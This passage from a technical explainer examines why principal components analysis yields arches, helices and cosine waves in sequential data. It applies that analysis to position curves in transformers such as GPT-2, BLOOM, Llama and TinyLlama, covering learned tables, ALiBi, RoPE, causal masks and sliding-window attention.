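| 3 | −0.71 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
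| 5 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.71 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 0.60 | −0.37 |

Component 1 rises from one end of the sequence to the other. Component 2 falls and then rises, so a plot of the first two is an upside-down arch. Component 3 falls, rises and falls again. In a plot of component 2 against component 3, the points circle the origin a little more than once, and adding component 1 as the height turns this loop into a helix. These three components hold 87% of the variance, so the plot would look like a faithful summary of the data.

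### Why the components are cosines

Suppose the similarity of two items depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence. Each diagonal of the Gram matrix is then constant, and multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers replaces each number with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. If the list is a cosine and *g*(*r*) is the similarity at distance *r*, the two neighbours at that distance contribute

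$$g(r)\,[\cos\omega(t+r)+\cos\omega(t-r)]=2\,g(r)\cos(\omega r)\cos(\omega t)$$

The values of a cosine at equal distances on either side of position *t* add up to a multiple of its value at *t*. Adding the contributions from all distances returns the same wave at a different size, so the wave is an eigenvector. When similarity fades smoothly with distance, the contributions to a slow wave mostly add up and those to a fast wave mostly cancel, so the slow waves get the largest eigenvalues and PCA lists them first.

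The argument fails near the ends of the sequence, where items lack neighbours on one side. According to *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008), the eigenvectors for items on a line are close to sinusoids when the matrix is large, while those for items on a closed ring, such as the four seasons, are exact sinusoids because a ring has no ends. On a line, the first two components are usually half a wave and a full wave, which form an arch when plotted against each other.

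The staircase differs slightly because its Gram matrix doesn't have constant diagonals. But the distances between its points depend only on their separation in the sequence, and those distances determine the centred Gram matrix.

When a random walk takes place in a space with many more dimensions than steps, its steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that component *k* of a long walk is a cosine with *k* half-waves and holds a share 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, where other researchers had noticed that two components hold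 most of the variance. In a random walk, the first two components hold about three-quarters of it.

### Votes, warblers and neurons

Psychologists call the arch the Guttman effect, and ecologists and archaeologists call it the horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) studies it in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. Multidimensional scaling, which rebuilds a Gram matrix from distances and plots its main eigenvectors, produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

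To explain these curves, Diaconis and colleagues placed imaginary legislators at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1 and let their similarity decay exponentially with distance. The two leading eigenvectors are approximately sin(3.67(*x* − ½)) and cos(6.39(*x* − ½)), with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The sine turns back just before each end of the line, which bends the tips of the curve inwards. In the real data, the order of members along the curves roughly agreed with outside ratings of how liberal they were, but the model produces the bend without a second political dimension.

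In population genetics, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves in the maps as traces of particular ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a grid that exchanged migrants at the same constant rate everywhere, with no special event. The first two components were still gradients across the map, and the next two usually looked like a saddle and a mound.

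They also analysed greenish warblers, birds whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The two populations that meet at the northern end don't interbreed, so genetically the ring is an open line. With 62 genetic markers, the first two components made a horseshoe, as expected for a line. The third had no clear relation to geography, and later ones looked like noise. The higher waves may therefore be missing in small datasets even when the theory predicts them.

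Neuroscience has a version in which many cells respond in almost the same way at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of a single bell-shaped response *z*(*t*). A cell whose response is shifted by a small time τ has approximately

$$z(t+\tau)\approx z(t)+\tau z'(t)$$

Across cells with different shifts, PCA finds a second component shaped like the slope of the bell and a third, from the next term of the expansion, shaped like its curvature. Each component has one more swing than the last, although there was only one signal. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that the same kind of wave arises from smoothness in time or space and from time shifts. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) and add that very different datasets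 can have similar principal components, so the components are poor evidence of what produced the data.

### The theorem for position vectors

Song and Zhong, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, bring this reasoning to transformers. They average a model's activations at each position over many texts and subtract the overall mean, which leaves one vector per position. Let *G* be the Gram matrix of these vectors for *T* positions, with every vector scaled to length 1. Their theorem says that for any number *k* of slow cosines there are mixing weights *B* such that

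$$\frac{1}{T}\left\|G-F_kB(F_kB)^\top\right\|\le\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,M_m$$

The columns of *F*ₖ are the *k* cosines. The left side measures how badly position vectors built only from those cosines reproduce the Gram matrix. On the right, *M*ₘ is the largest *m*-th order difference in the Gram matrix, which is large if similarity changes abruptly from one pair of positions to the next. If *M*₁ is moderate, doubling the number of cosines halves the bound. With *m* = 2, doubling would cut the bound to a quarter, but the proof reflects the matrix at its edges, so higher orders help only if the matrix is also smooth across those edges after reflection.

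The bound is loose. For a circle that turns once over the whole sequence, *M*₁ is about 39, and the right side stays above 1 until *k* reaches 30. Setting *B* to zero always keeps the left side at 1 or less, so the theorem gives no information for smaller *k*, even though a few cosines describe a circle well. The theorem also covers only smooth matrices. The random walk's similarity matrix has a sharp ridge along the diagonal, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it, yet PCA still finds cosines. Because *B* can mix the cosines in any proportions, the result applies equally to vectors that rotate and vectors that only drift.

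A smooth set of position vectors fits into a few dimensions because low frequencies account for most of its Gram matrix. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies in each direction of the matrix account for 95% of its squared coefficients, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition problems, the Gram matrix was broken up, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half. A model may therefore or may not learn the smoothness that PCA turns into waves, depending on its data.

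### An encoding made entirely of circles

The fixed sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer is a useful test because we know exactly what is in it: 256 sine and cosine pairs, each circling at its own speed. Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, compare the pairs to the hands of a clock. The inner product of positions *s* and *t* is

$$p(s)\cdot p(t)=\sum_i\cos\omega_i(s-t)$$

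where ωᵢ is the speed of pair *i*. It depends only on *s* − *t*, so the diagonals are exactly constant. The value is 256 for a position with itself, about 174 at a distance of ten, 112 at a hundred and under 50 at a thousand.

The similarity between position encodings fades with distance, and PCA treats it like any other similarity that does so. Over the first 1,000 positions, the first component rises from one end to the other and the second rises and falls once, so plotting them against each other gives an arch. By a rough calculation from the inner products, these two components hold only about a fifth of the variance. Much of the rest is in the encoding's faster rotations. The encoding consists entirely of rotations, but the standard plot of the first two components doesn't show one complete turn, so PCA can hide real circles as well as produce false ones.

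The variance is so spread out because the inner product drops steeply over the first few positions. Song and Zhong observe this drop as spikes on the diagonal of the encoding's Gram matrix. They find that GPT-2's learned position vectors have a smoother matrix, concentrated in fewer dimensions and lower frequencies, so training did not simply reproduce the fixed sinusoids.

Lu and Guo also report that the positional part of the activations follows a helix in the deeper layers of both the encoder and the decoder. Some of the circles added at the input may well survive that far. But any smooth path would look much the same in three principal components, so the helix alone can't show whether they do.

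### The helix in GPT-2 without PCA

Three dimensions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position embedding table, but they would hold 83% of the variance in a random walk. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence for a helix than it seems.

The distances between rows are a better guide. In the staircase, the distance between two rows always grows with the gap between their positions. On a slowly climbing helix, the distance shrinks as the gap approaches each full turn, so rows one turn apart are more alike than rows half a turn apart. The periodic similarity that Wang and Chen found in GPT-2's table fits the helix, not the staircase. They measured it across all 768 coordinates, so PCA cannot have caused it.

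The wave-like columns that Scherlis plotted also come straight from the table, without PCA. They are weaker evidence, because a single coordinate of a random walk also wanders up and down and can look like a wave over a short stretch. However, it would not keep a regular period or share one with other coordinates. Kamoda and colleagues calculated an oscillating position term from the attention weights, which is a third sign that doesn't depend on PCA.

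The sizes of the components also suggest a real rotation in GPT-2's position table. A circle has two equal components, each with 50% of the variance, while a random walk's first component has 61%, four times as much as its second. Song and Zhong report a "stable rank" (the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component) of 2.05 for the position vectors at GPT-2's input, over 512 positions, so the largest component has about 49%. Other shapes could also give 49%, but together with the periodic similarity, this figure makes a real rotation very likely.

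### Controls for other cases

When economists apply PCA to many series that drift independently, such as prices, they can find what look like common factors. According to *Spurious Factors in Data with Local to Unit Roots*, these factors resemble cosine waves and seem to explain a very large part of the variation. To check for this, Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, advise always comparing the analysis of the series with an analysis of their changes from one period to the next.

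The same comparison works for position vectors. The steps of the staircase are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, so PCA finds no leading direction among them. The steps along a circle turn at the same rate as the circle, so they also form a circle. But noise limits the method. If a full turn takes 500 positions, each step is only about an eightieth of the radius, so steps between positions further apart will give a clearer answer.

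Another option is to estimate the rotation from one part of the sequence and use it to predict the rest. The prediction holds for a real circle but fails for the staircase, which continues in a direction that no earlier step used.

Shuffled data can also provide a baseline, but the result depends heavily on how the data are shuffled. Neuroscientists have met this problem in a long dispute over rotations in motor cortex activity during movement. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, and the rotations in the PCA plot remained. In *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS*, the rotations disappeared after a shuffle that inverted each electrode's response in half the conditions. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational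 dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reports that researchers then found the original shuffles too weak to detect trivial rotations and devised more complex shuffles.

A shuffle can show only whether a pattern follows from the properties the shuffle preserves. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* uses artificial data that keep the main averages and covariances of the recordings and are otherwise random. For a position table, keeping all the covariances between positions would be useless, because they make up the Gram matrix, which already fixes the helix. A better control would shuffle the steps between neighbouring rows and add them up again, which keeps the length of every step and both ends of the path. The new table may still produce waves under PCA, but rows one turn of the helix apart will no longer be especially similar, except by chance.

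## Position curves in models that add no position vector

Models with ALiBi or RoPE have no position table like GPT-2's, so the residual stream starts with only token vectors, and any position curve must form inside the network. Such curves do form, but they are much smaller than GPT-2's, and the causal mask alone can produce much of their shape.

### Splitting an activation into four parts

Song and Zhong, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use averages to separate the position curve from everything else in an activation. They run many texts through a model and write the activation at position *t* of text *c* as

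$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part, pos, is the mean over texts at position *t*, minus μ. The context part, ctx, is the mean over all positions of text *c*, minus μ. The remainder includes most of what depends on the particular token.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with values 3 and 5 at the two positions of one text and 7 and 13 at the two positions of another. The global mean is 7. The position means are 5 and 9, so the position parts are −2 and 2. The text means are 4 and 10, so the context parts are −3 and 3. The first activation, 3, is then 7 − 2 − 3 plus a remainder of 1.

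Song and Zhong applied this to four trained models over 512 positions. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the plots, and the final layer, where the position part is usually small. The BLOOM model in the table below is the 560-million-parameter version of a multilingual model that uses ALiBi.

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size, OpenWebText | Relative size, WikiText | Estimated rank, OpenWebText |
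|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned table | 0.84 | 0.76 | 11.4 |
| BERT | Learned table | 0.78 | 0.76 | 12.5 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.31 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.14 | 0.07 | 9.4 |

The relative size is the spread of the position parts along their strongest direction, divided by the spread of all the centred activations along their own strongest direction. Squaring it gives a ratio of variances, which is about 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for Llama 2. The estimated rank is the number of dimensions in which the position parts stand out from noise, and it is near 10 in all four models.

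The position curve in BLOOM must come from the model's layers rather than its input. The curve's relative size at the input is 0.012, which is about what chance would leave, since averaging 6,400 texts shrinks random variation by a factor of 80. It is 0.14 at the next layer listed and exceeds 0.5 near the top of the network.

The models differ more than their similar ranks suggest. Llama 2's stable rank stays between 1.00 and 1.05 through almost all the layers listed, while GPT-2's is about 2. So a single direction holds nearly all the variance of Llama 2's position parts, and the other eight or so dimensions are real but hold very little. A few activations with very large norms near the start of the text could cause this, even with the first token removed. The four models also differ in size, training data and, in BERT's case, training task, so the table can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

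Even GPT-2 may not simply pass its learned position vectors from layer to layer. On random tokens, its activations become about eleven times longer in the first layer and nearly perpendicular to the input activations. Song and Zhong conclude that the residual connections don't explain why the curve looks similar across layers. But they compared whole activations, and a large vector common to all of them could hide a position component that stayed unchanged.

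### What the text contributes

A position mean picks up anything that depends on position, including regularities in the texts. If documents tend to open with a title, the average activation at position 3 will reflect titles. To check for this, Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences of randomly chosen tokens. The curve remained, with an estimated rank of 10.4, and the ten lowest frequencies in each direction of the Gram matrix held 95.6% of its squared coefficients. The curve therefore appears without ordinary text as input, although BLOOM's weights come from training on text.

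Their addition model shows the effect of different training data. It has four layers and reads sums character by character, written as "a+b=c", where *a* and *b* have five to ten digits. It answered more than 99% of them correctly. Its Gram matrix has breaks, so the ten lowest frequencies hold only about half of the squared coefficients, against over 99% in GPT-2. The true gap is wider than these figures suggest, because the addition model has only 33 positions and its ten lowest frequencies cover about 9% of all the coefficients, compared with 0.04% in GPT-2.

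The format of the sums probably causes some of the breaks. The first five characters are always digits, but the sixth can be a digit or a plus sign, so the average activation can jump there. Song and Zhong repeated the experiment with RoPE instead of the learned table and again found broken matrices. Both versions had a causal mask, so the mask doesn't guarantee a smooth position curve after training. Song and Zhong suspect that the breaks also explain why the models failed on shorter sums, where accuracy was between 8% and 39% for numbers of one to four digits. But the models had never seen numbers that short, which may be enough to explain the failures.

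### How a causal mask supplies position

Take a model with no position encoding at all, in which every text begins with the same special start token. Suppose one head in the first layer gives all tokens the same key. Its scores are then equal, and the token at position *t* spreads its attention evenly over the *t* tokens it can see. Let the value be 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The head's output at position *t* is

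$$\frac{1}{t}(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac{1}{t}$$

For the text "start the dog barked", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Any other four-token text would give the same numbers. The feed-forward network can then convert 1/*t* to *t*.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) use this construction in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* to prove that suitable weights let the first layer write each token's absolute position into its activation. A second theorem covers relative position. Once the activations contain these positions, a later head can form the query (1, −*t*) for the token at position *t* and the key (*i*, 1) for the token at position *i*, and their inner product is *i* − *t*. For a query at position 5, the score is 0 for the token itself, −2 for the token at position 3 and −4 for the start token, so the penalty grows linearly with distance, as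 in ALiBi.

Both theorems show only that such weights exist. The signal also weakens quickly with position. Outputs at positions 5 and 6 differ by 0.033, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by a millionth, which would be hard for a real feed-forward network to detect.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten small tasks, such as copying and sorting, using five ways of handling position, including no encoding. The attention patterns of the models with no encoding were most like those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on the range that the distance between tokens falls in. They were least like those of models with RoPE or fixed sinusoids. The comparison uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so it shows that some heads behave alike, but other heads could still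 be counting positions.

### The shape that even attention draws

The same arithmetic predicts a shape. Let the start token have value *s* and let the values of ordinary tokens average *v*. With even attention, the mean output at position *t* is

$$\frac{s+(t-1)v}{t}=v+\frac{s-v}{t}$$

These points lie on a straight line from *s* to *v*. Position 2 is halfway along, position 10 is 90% of the way and position 100 is 99% of the way. A plot would show a few early positions spread out in order and the rest packed together near *v*.

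Further layers spread the positions out. If a second layer also attends evenly, and we ignore what the stream adds, its output at position *t* averages the first-layer outputs up to *t*. The start token's share is then:

| Position | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this growing influence of early tokens and finds that it counteracts the preference for nearby tokens that RoPE can create within a layer.

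The line of position means can bend into a curve, without any position vector, when heads differ in how they spread attention over earlier tokens. In an ALiBi head with a slope of 1/2 and otherwise equal scores, the start token's share of attention is 0.38 at position 2, 0.19 at position 3 and 0.06 at position 5. In a head that attends evenly, the shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20. Plotting one head's shares against the other's gives a curve, and in a model with many slopes the curve extends through many dimensions.

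RoPE can shape the path in the same way, but it can't create one when every token in the text is identical. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head attends unevenly even in that case. The head's output is still the same at every position, because any weighted average of identical values is that value. RoPE can add position information to the residual stream only by shifting weight between tokens that differ.

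### Position in untrained networks

Without a start token, the mean output of even attention is *v* at every position, and the average over texts shows no curve. Position is still present in how much the output varies. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked this out for a network with random weights, no position encoding and random input vectors. The output at position *t* averages *t* independent values, so its variance is proportional to 1/*t*. With vectors of 768 numbers and starting weights of standard deviation 0.02, as in GPT-2 small, it is

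$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{t}=\frac{768^2\times 0.02^4}{t}\approx\frac{0.094}{t}$$

The position signal survives LayerNorm because the stream holds the sum of the attention output and the token's own vector, and rescaling that sum doesn't change the proportion each part contributes. The token's own vector has a variance of 0.0004 at every position, but the variance of the attention output falls with position. Attention supplies over 99% of the sum's variance at position 1, half at about position 236, and about a third at position 512.

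Chi and colleagues trained a small probe to predict each token's position from such a frozen random network. Always guessing the middle of a 512-token sequence gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe's average error was lower, and it fell as they added layers. In BERT, every token attends to the whole text, so the variance is the same at every position and a probe cannot read position from it. After training a model with a causal mask on web text, they found that the lowest layer still followed the 1/*t* rule closely, while the middle and top layers departed from it.

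Zuo and colleagues argue that similarity between neighbours is a more robust signal than variance. Their score for this similarity was 0.99 or 1.00 in the last layer of untrained networks on all four tasks. Training lowered the score for addition, reversing digits (to 0.83), finding a digit's place in a string (0.83) and working out how a list had been reordered (0.76). When the same score was applied to the lengths of the activations, it fell much further with training, and in one trained network the lengths in the last layer were in reverse order. The networks had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and the inputs were only 9 to 22 tokens long.

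Input length matters a great deal here. If the values are unrelated to one another, the cosine similarity between the average of the first *m* and the average of the first *n* is

$$\sqrt{m/n}\qquad(m\le n)$$

Positions 10 and 20 have a similarity of 0.71, but positions 990 and 1,000 have 0.995. Dawes and colleagues derive essentially this formula and confirm the effect in untrained networks with 8,000-token inputs, where the outputs at late positions are almost indistinguishable.

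The similarity depends only on the ratio of the two positions, so moving from position 1 to 2 changes the direction of the output as much as moving from 500 to 1,000. The similarity decays exponentially with distance on a logarithmic scale. PCA on the outputs for a single text should therefore produce an arch and further waves, as it does for imaginary legislators on a line, with the waves growing wider towards the end of the text. This requires no learned weights. But the arch would point in a different direction for every text, so averaging over texts would remove it. This means that an arch in a plot of position means, unlike one in a single-text plot, needs a fixed start token or some other asymmetry.

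### The same model with three encodings

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) compared versions of a single model, which is fairer than comparing GPT-2 with Llama 2. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens in versions with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no position encoding. They then averaged activations over 32,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. The versions aren't fully independent, because they all started from weights trained with RoPE.

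In the versions with full attention, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position vectors after the first layer, and the rest were bunched together. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread evenly across all positions. Uniform attention should produce this order, with the earliest tokens becoming distinct first and the difference then spreading to later ones.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the early tokens are the source by deleting those tokens' position vectors inside attention and measuring how much the position vectors of tokens after the 256th changed. They also recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

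| Version | Tokens affected | Similarity to original position vectors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoding | None | 1 | 7.56 |
| No encoding | 1 to 4 | −0.18 | Over 1,000 |
| No encoding | 4 to 256 | 0.91 | 13.36 |
| RoPE | None | 1 | 6.06 |
| RoPE | 1 to 4 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| RoPE | 4 to 256 | 0.99 | 6.24 |

Without a position encoding, the whole position curve depends on the first four tokens. With RoPE, it depends on them much less, which suggests that RoPE contributes to the curve or at least helps the model rebuild it.

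However, when Dong and colleagues removed only the difference between the first four tokens' position vectors and the average position vector, the similarity in the RoPE version fell to 0.17 and perplexity rose above 1,000. This milder deletion did far more damage, so the outcome depends heavily on what a deletion leaves in place. The change in the position vectors is hard to interpret, because models also rely on the first tokens for purposes other than position, and a model with a perplexity above 1,000 has stopped working.

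The position vectors affect attention in both versions. In the plotted layer and head, removing the vectors from queries and keys largely eliminated the preference for nearby tokens in the version with no encoding. It also flattened this preference in the RoPE version, even though RoPE was still applied.

### LLaMA's tail and cloud

Ning and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 analysis on LLaMA-7B, which uses RoPE, averaging over 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. In the plots of the leading components, the earliest positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The plots of the later components show only a shapeless cloud, whereas every GPT-2 plot had a clear pattern.

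The tail could not be attributed to RoPE, because RoPE adds no position vector to examine separately. It may instead arise because attention outputs converge as later tokens average over more predecessors.

The convergence explanation requires only the causal mask and a distinctive first token to predict a curve with a tail and a dense end. But it is too simple to describe a trained model, because trained heads seldom attend evenly. Many put a large share of their attention on the first token at every position, and that share doesn't fall as 1/*t*.

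The cloud may be partly noise. Averaging 64 passages reduces the variation between passages only to about 0.125 of its original size. That is close to the relative size of 0.14 that Song and Zhong found for the position part of Llama 2, a similar model. Noise of that size could easily hide a faint curve through the later positions. Song and Zhong averaged over thousands of texts and saw a continuous curve in Llama 2.

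Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) test this more directly in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, using attention scores from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, all of which use RoPE. They predicted each score from the distance between the two tokens, with a separate free value for every distance, then measured how much adding the absolute positions improved the prediction. For Llama, absolute position explained a further 30% of the variance among the first five query positions, 3% between positions 12 and 25, and 0.3% beyond position 200. In a smaller Llama, the effect was on average almost the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text, so it doesn't depend on what the text says.

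Removing the causal mask from the trained models cut the average signal to 35% of its original size in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen, while switching off RoPE roughly doubled or tripled it. General damage to the models would not obviously push the signal in opposite directions, so the results suggest that the mask is the likelier source of absolute position information in these models and that RoPE partly hides this information.

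Ruscio and colleagues attribute the mask's contribution to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later positions. But their regression models the scores before softmax, and the denominator can affect those only in later layers, by changing what its own layer writes into the residual stream. Their division of the signal between the denominator and the stream is therefore less certain than the finding that the mask matters.

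The mask also explains why the start of the text is so distinctive. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation in every layer depends only on its own identity. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the first token is always the same start token, its activation was identical across eight prompts and about fourteen times as long as a typical activation later in the text. Ning and colleagues found that most tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary produce unusually long activations when they come first, so the start token isn't essential. Later tokens attend to this long, constant vector, which gives the network a fixed reference for telling positions apart. With the mask off, replacing the start token's input vector with that of a random token removed 40% of the remaining absolute-position signal at the first five positions.

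### Models that mix kinds of layer

Sliding-window attention, which lets a token see only the last *w* tokens, produces a different geometry. Past the start of the text, every output averages the same number of values. With even attention and unrelated values, two outputs *d* positions apart have a similarity of

$$1-\frac{d}{w}$$

until the windows stop overlapping, and zero after that. With a window of 64, neighbours share 63 of their 64 values whether they are at positions 100 and 101 or at 8,000 and 8,001. Unlike the similarity that full attention produces, this one doesn't fade as the text gets longer.

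It also contains no information about absolute position. Each text traces a smooth path, but the mean over texts should be the same at every position beyond those that the first tokens can influence. Dong and colleagues observed this in a version of TinyLlama with a window of 512 and no position encoding. After the first layer, only the initial tokens had distinct position vectors, and each further layer extended this distinct region by 512 positions. All positions beyond the region had nearly the same vector.

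Many recent models combine window layers, or other layers that favour recent tokens, with global layers that have no position encoding. A global layer can attend directly to the start of the text, so it could reintroduce absolute position. Dawes and colleagues report that probes trained by Puvvada and colleagues (2025) could read absolute position from models in which every layer used global attention without a position encoding, but not from models that mixed such layers with window layers.

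In the mixed models that Dawes and colleagues trained, smaller windows made neighbours more similar and lowered prediction error, down to the smallest window they tried, 64. When the window layers had no RoPE either, models with large windows performed very badly, and their global layers didn't develop a consistent preference for recent tokens. The geometry seems useful here, since performance broke down in the models where it was weakest. But window size also changes what a layer can compute, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry.

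*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examines how the choice of position encoding affects the way models retrieve items from a prompt. Models with RoPE in every layer all scored at least 0.59 on a measure of reliance on position, while those that varied their encoding between layers all scored 0.53 or less. In models trained for a controlled comparison, adding window layers while keeping RoPE everywhere did not reduce this reliance. Removing RoPE from the global layers did reduce it, and the models' internal record of position also became less accurate. The position information that a model ends up with therefore depends on RoPE, even though RoPE writes no position vector into the stream.

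## Rotary encoding and the curves traced by queries and keys

RoPE moves every query and key along a fixed path as the token's position advances, without adding anything to the residual stream. The path is a clear case of imposed geometry because training can't remove it, though training does set the size of each part of the path and what a head uses it for.

### The rotation

Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced RoPE in 2021 to make scores depend only on relative position. To see why rotation does this, take a query *q* and a key *k* with two coordinates each, and turn a vector at position *i* through the angle *i*ω with the matrix

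$$R(\alpha)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha&\cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}$$

The transpose of a rotation turns the other way, and the angles of successive rotations add up. The score between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* is therefore

$$(R(i\omega)q)^\top(R(j\omega)k)=q^\top R(-i\omega)R(j\omega)k=q^\top R((j-i)\omega)\,k$$

and only the difference *j* − *i* remains.

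Real heads have more coordinates, such as 128 in Llama 2. RoPE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, so the full matrix has small rotations down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With *d* coordinates and a base *b*, pair *r* turns by

$$\omega_r=b^{-2r/d}\ \text{radians per token},\qquad r=0,\dots,\tfrac d2-1$$

The usual base is 10,000, though Llama 3 uses 500,000. The score is the sum of the pairs' contributions.

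With four coordinates and a base of 10,000, the first pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the second by 0.01, so they complete a turn every 6.3 and 628 tokens respectively. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0, 1, 0) before rotation. At position 3 the key becomes (−0.99, 0.14, 1.00, 0.03), and at position 5 the query becomes (0.28, −0.96, 1.00, 0.05). Their inner product is 0.58. At positions 803 and 805 both vectors are different, but their inner product is still 0.58, because at a distance of two tokens it is always cos 2 + cos 0.02.

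| Distance in tokens | Fast pair | Slow pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| 628 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens sharply but almost repeats after six tokens. The slow pair changes noticeably only over hundreds of tokens.

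Su and colleagues also argued that RoPE makes scores fall with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, show that this holds only for special vectors, such as queries and keys whose entries are all ones. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at that distance. So a head can learn to prefer nearby tokens with RoPE, but RoPE doesn't force it to.

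### The path of a key

If the same key is placed at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, rotary encoding moves each pair of its coordinates around a circle centred on the origin at angular speed ω*ᵣ*. The whole vector keeps its length, and its path lies on a product of these circles, one for each pair. The weights determine only the radius of each circle, which can be zero, and the starting point on it.

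PCA of these keys must show waves. If ρ*ᵣ* is the radius in pair *r*, the inner product of the key at position *s* with the same key at position *t* is

$$\sum_r \rho_r^2\cos\omega_r(s-t)$$

The same formula describes the original transformer's fixed sinusoids, except that their circles all have the same radius. Since the formula depends only on the distance, the main components are again close to sinusoids, but here the keys actually rotate.

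The shape of the PCA plot depends on the radii. If most of the key's length is in a fast pair, the first two components show a circle that the points go round many times. If most of it is in a very slow pair, they show a short arc. In the four-coordinate example the radii are equal, so all four components have almost the same variance over 628 positions, and PCA could mix the two circles into plots that resemble neither.

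The tokens in a real text have different keys, but the keys in a head are similar enough before rotation that the path remains recognisable. *TriAttention* (2026) measures how closely the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B align before rotation by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A value of 1 means they all point the same way. About 90% of heads scored above 0.95, and the results barely differed between mathematics, code and chat. When plotted in one pair's plane, the vectors form a tight clump before rotation and an arc after it.

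If every query and key were at its average, the score would be a fixed function of distance. *TriAttention* computes that function for each head and compares it with the actual scores. The mean correlation across three models was above 0.5. Distance alone therefore predicts a good part of the scores, and the rest must depend on the particular tokens.

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, studied how the rotation spreads these clumps out. In Llama 3 8B, a single direction accounts on average for over 75% of the squared length of a head's queries and keys before rotation. Rotation preserves the total squared length, so it can only move some of that total from this direction into others. They prove that if all the keys are multiples of one vector, rotation over a long enough text multiplies the stable rank by at least 2 and at most *d*. The factor is 2 when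 the vector has all its length in one pair of coordinates, because rotation then traces a circle, which extends equally in two directions. It reaches *d* when the length is spread evenly over all the pairs, so that the rotated keys use all *d* dimensions.

### Where the rotation doesn't reach

RoPE does not rotate the values or the residual stream, so it can produce order in the stream only through the attention weights, as it does in LLaMA's position curve. RoPE also cannot explain a helix of whole numbers, because its angles depend on a token's position, not on the number the token represents.

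The interpretation of a circle therefore depends on where researchers record the activations. Rotation itself can produce a circle in the keys, so finding one there after rotation is almost no evidence about the effect of training. A circle in the keys before rotation, in the values or in the residual stream would need another explanation.

### Fast pairs and slow pairs in trained heads

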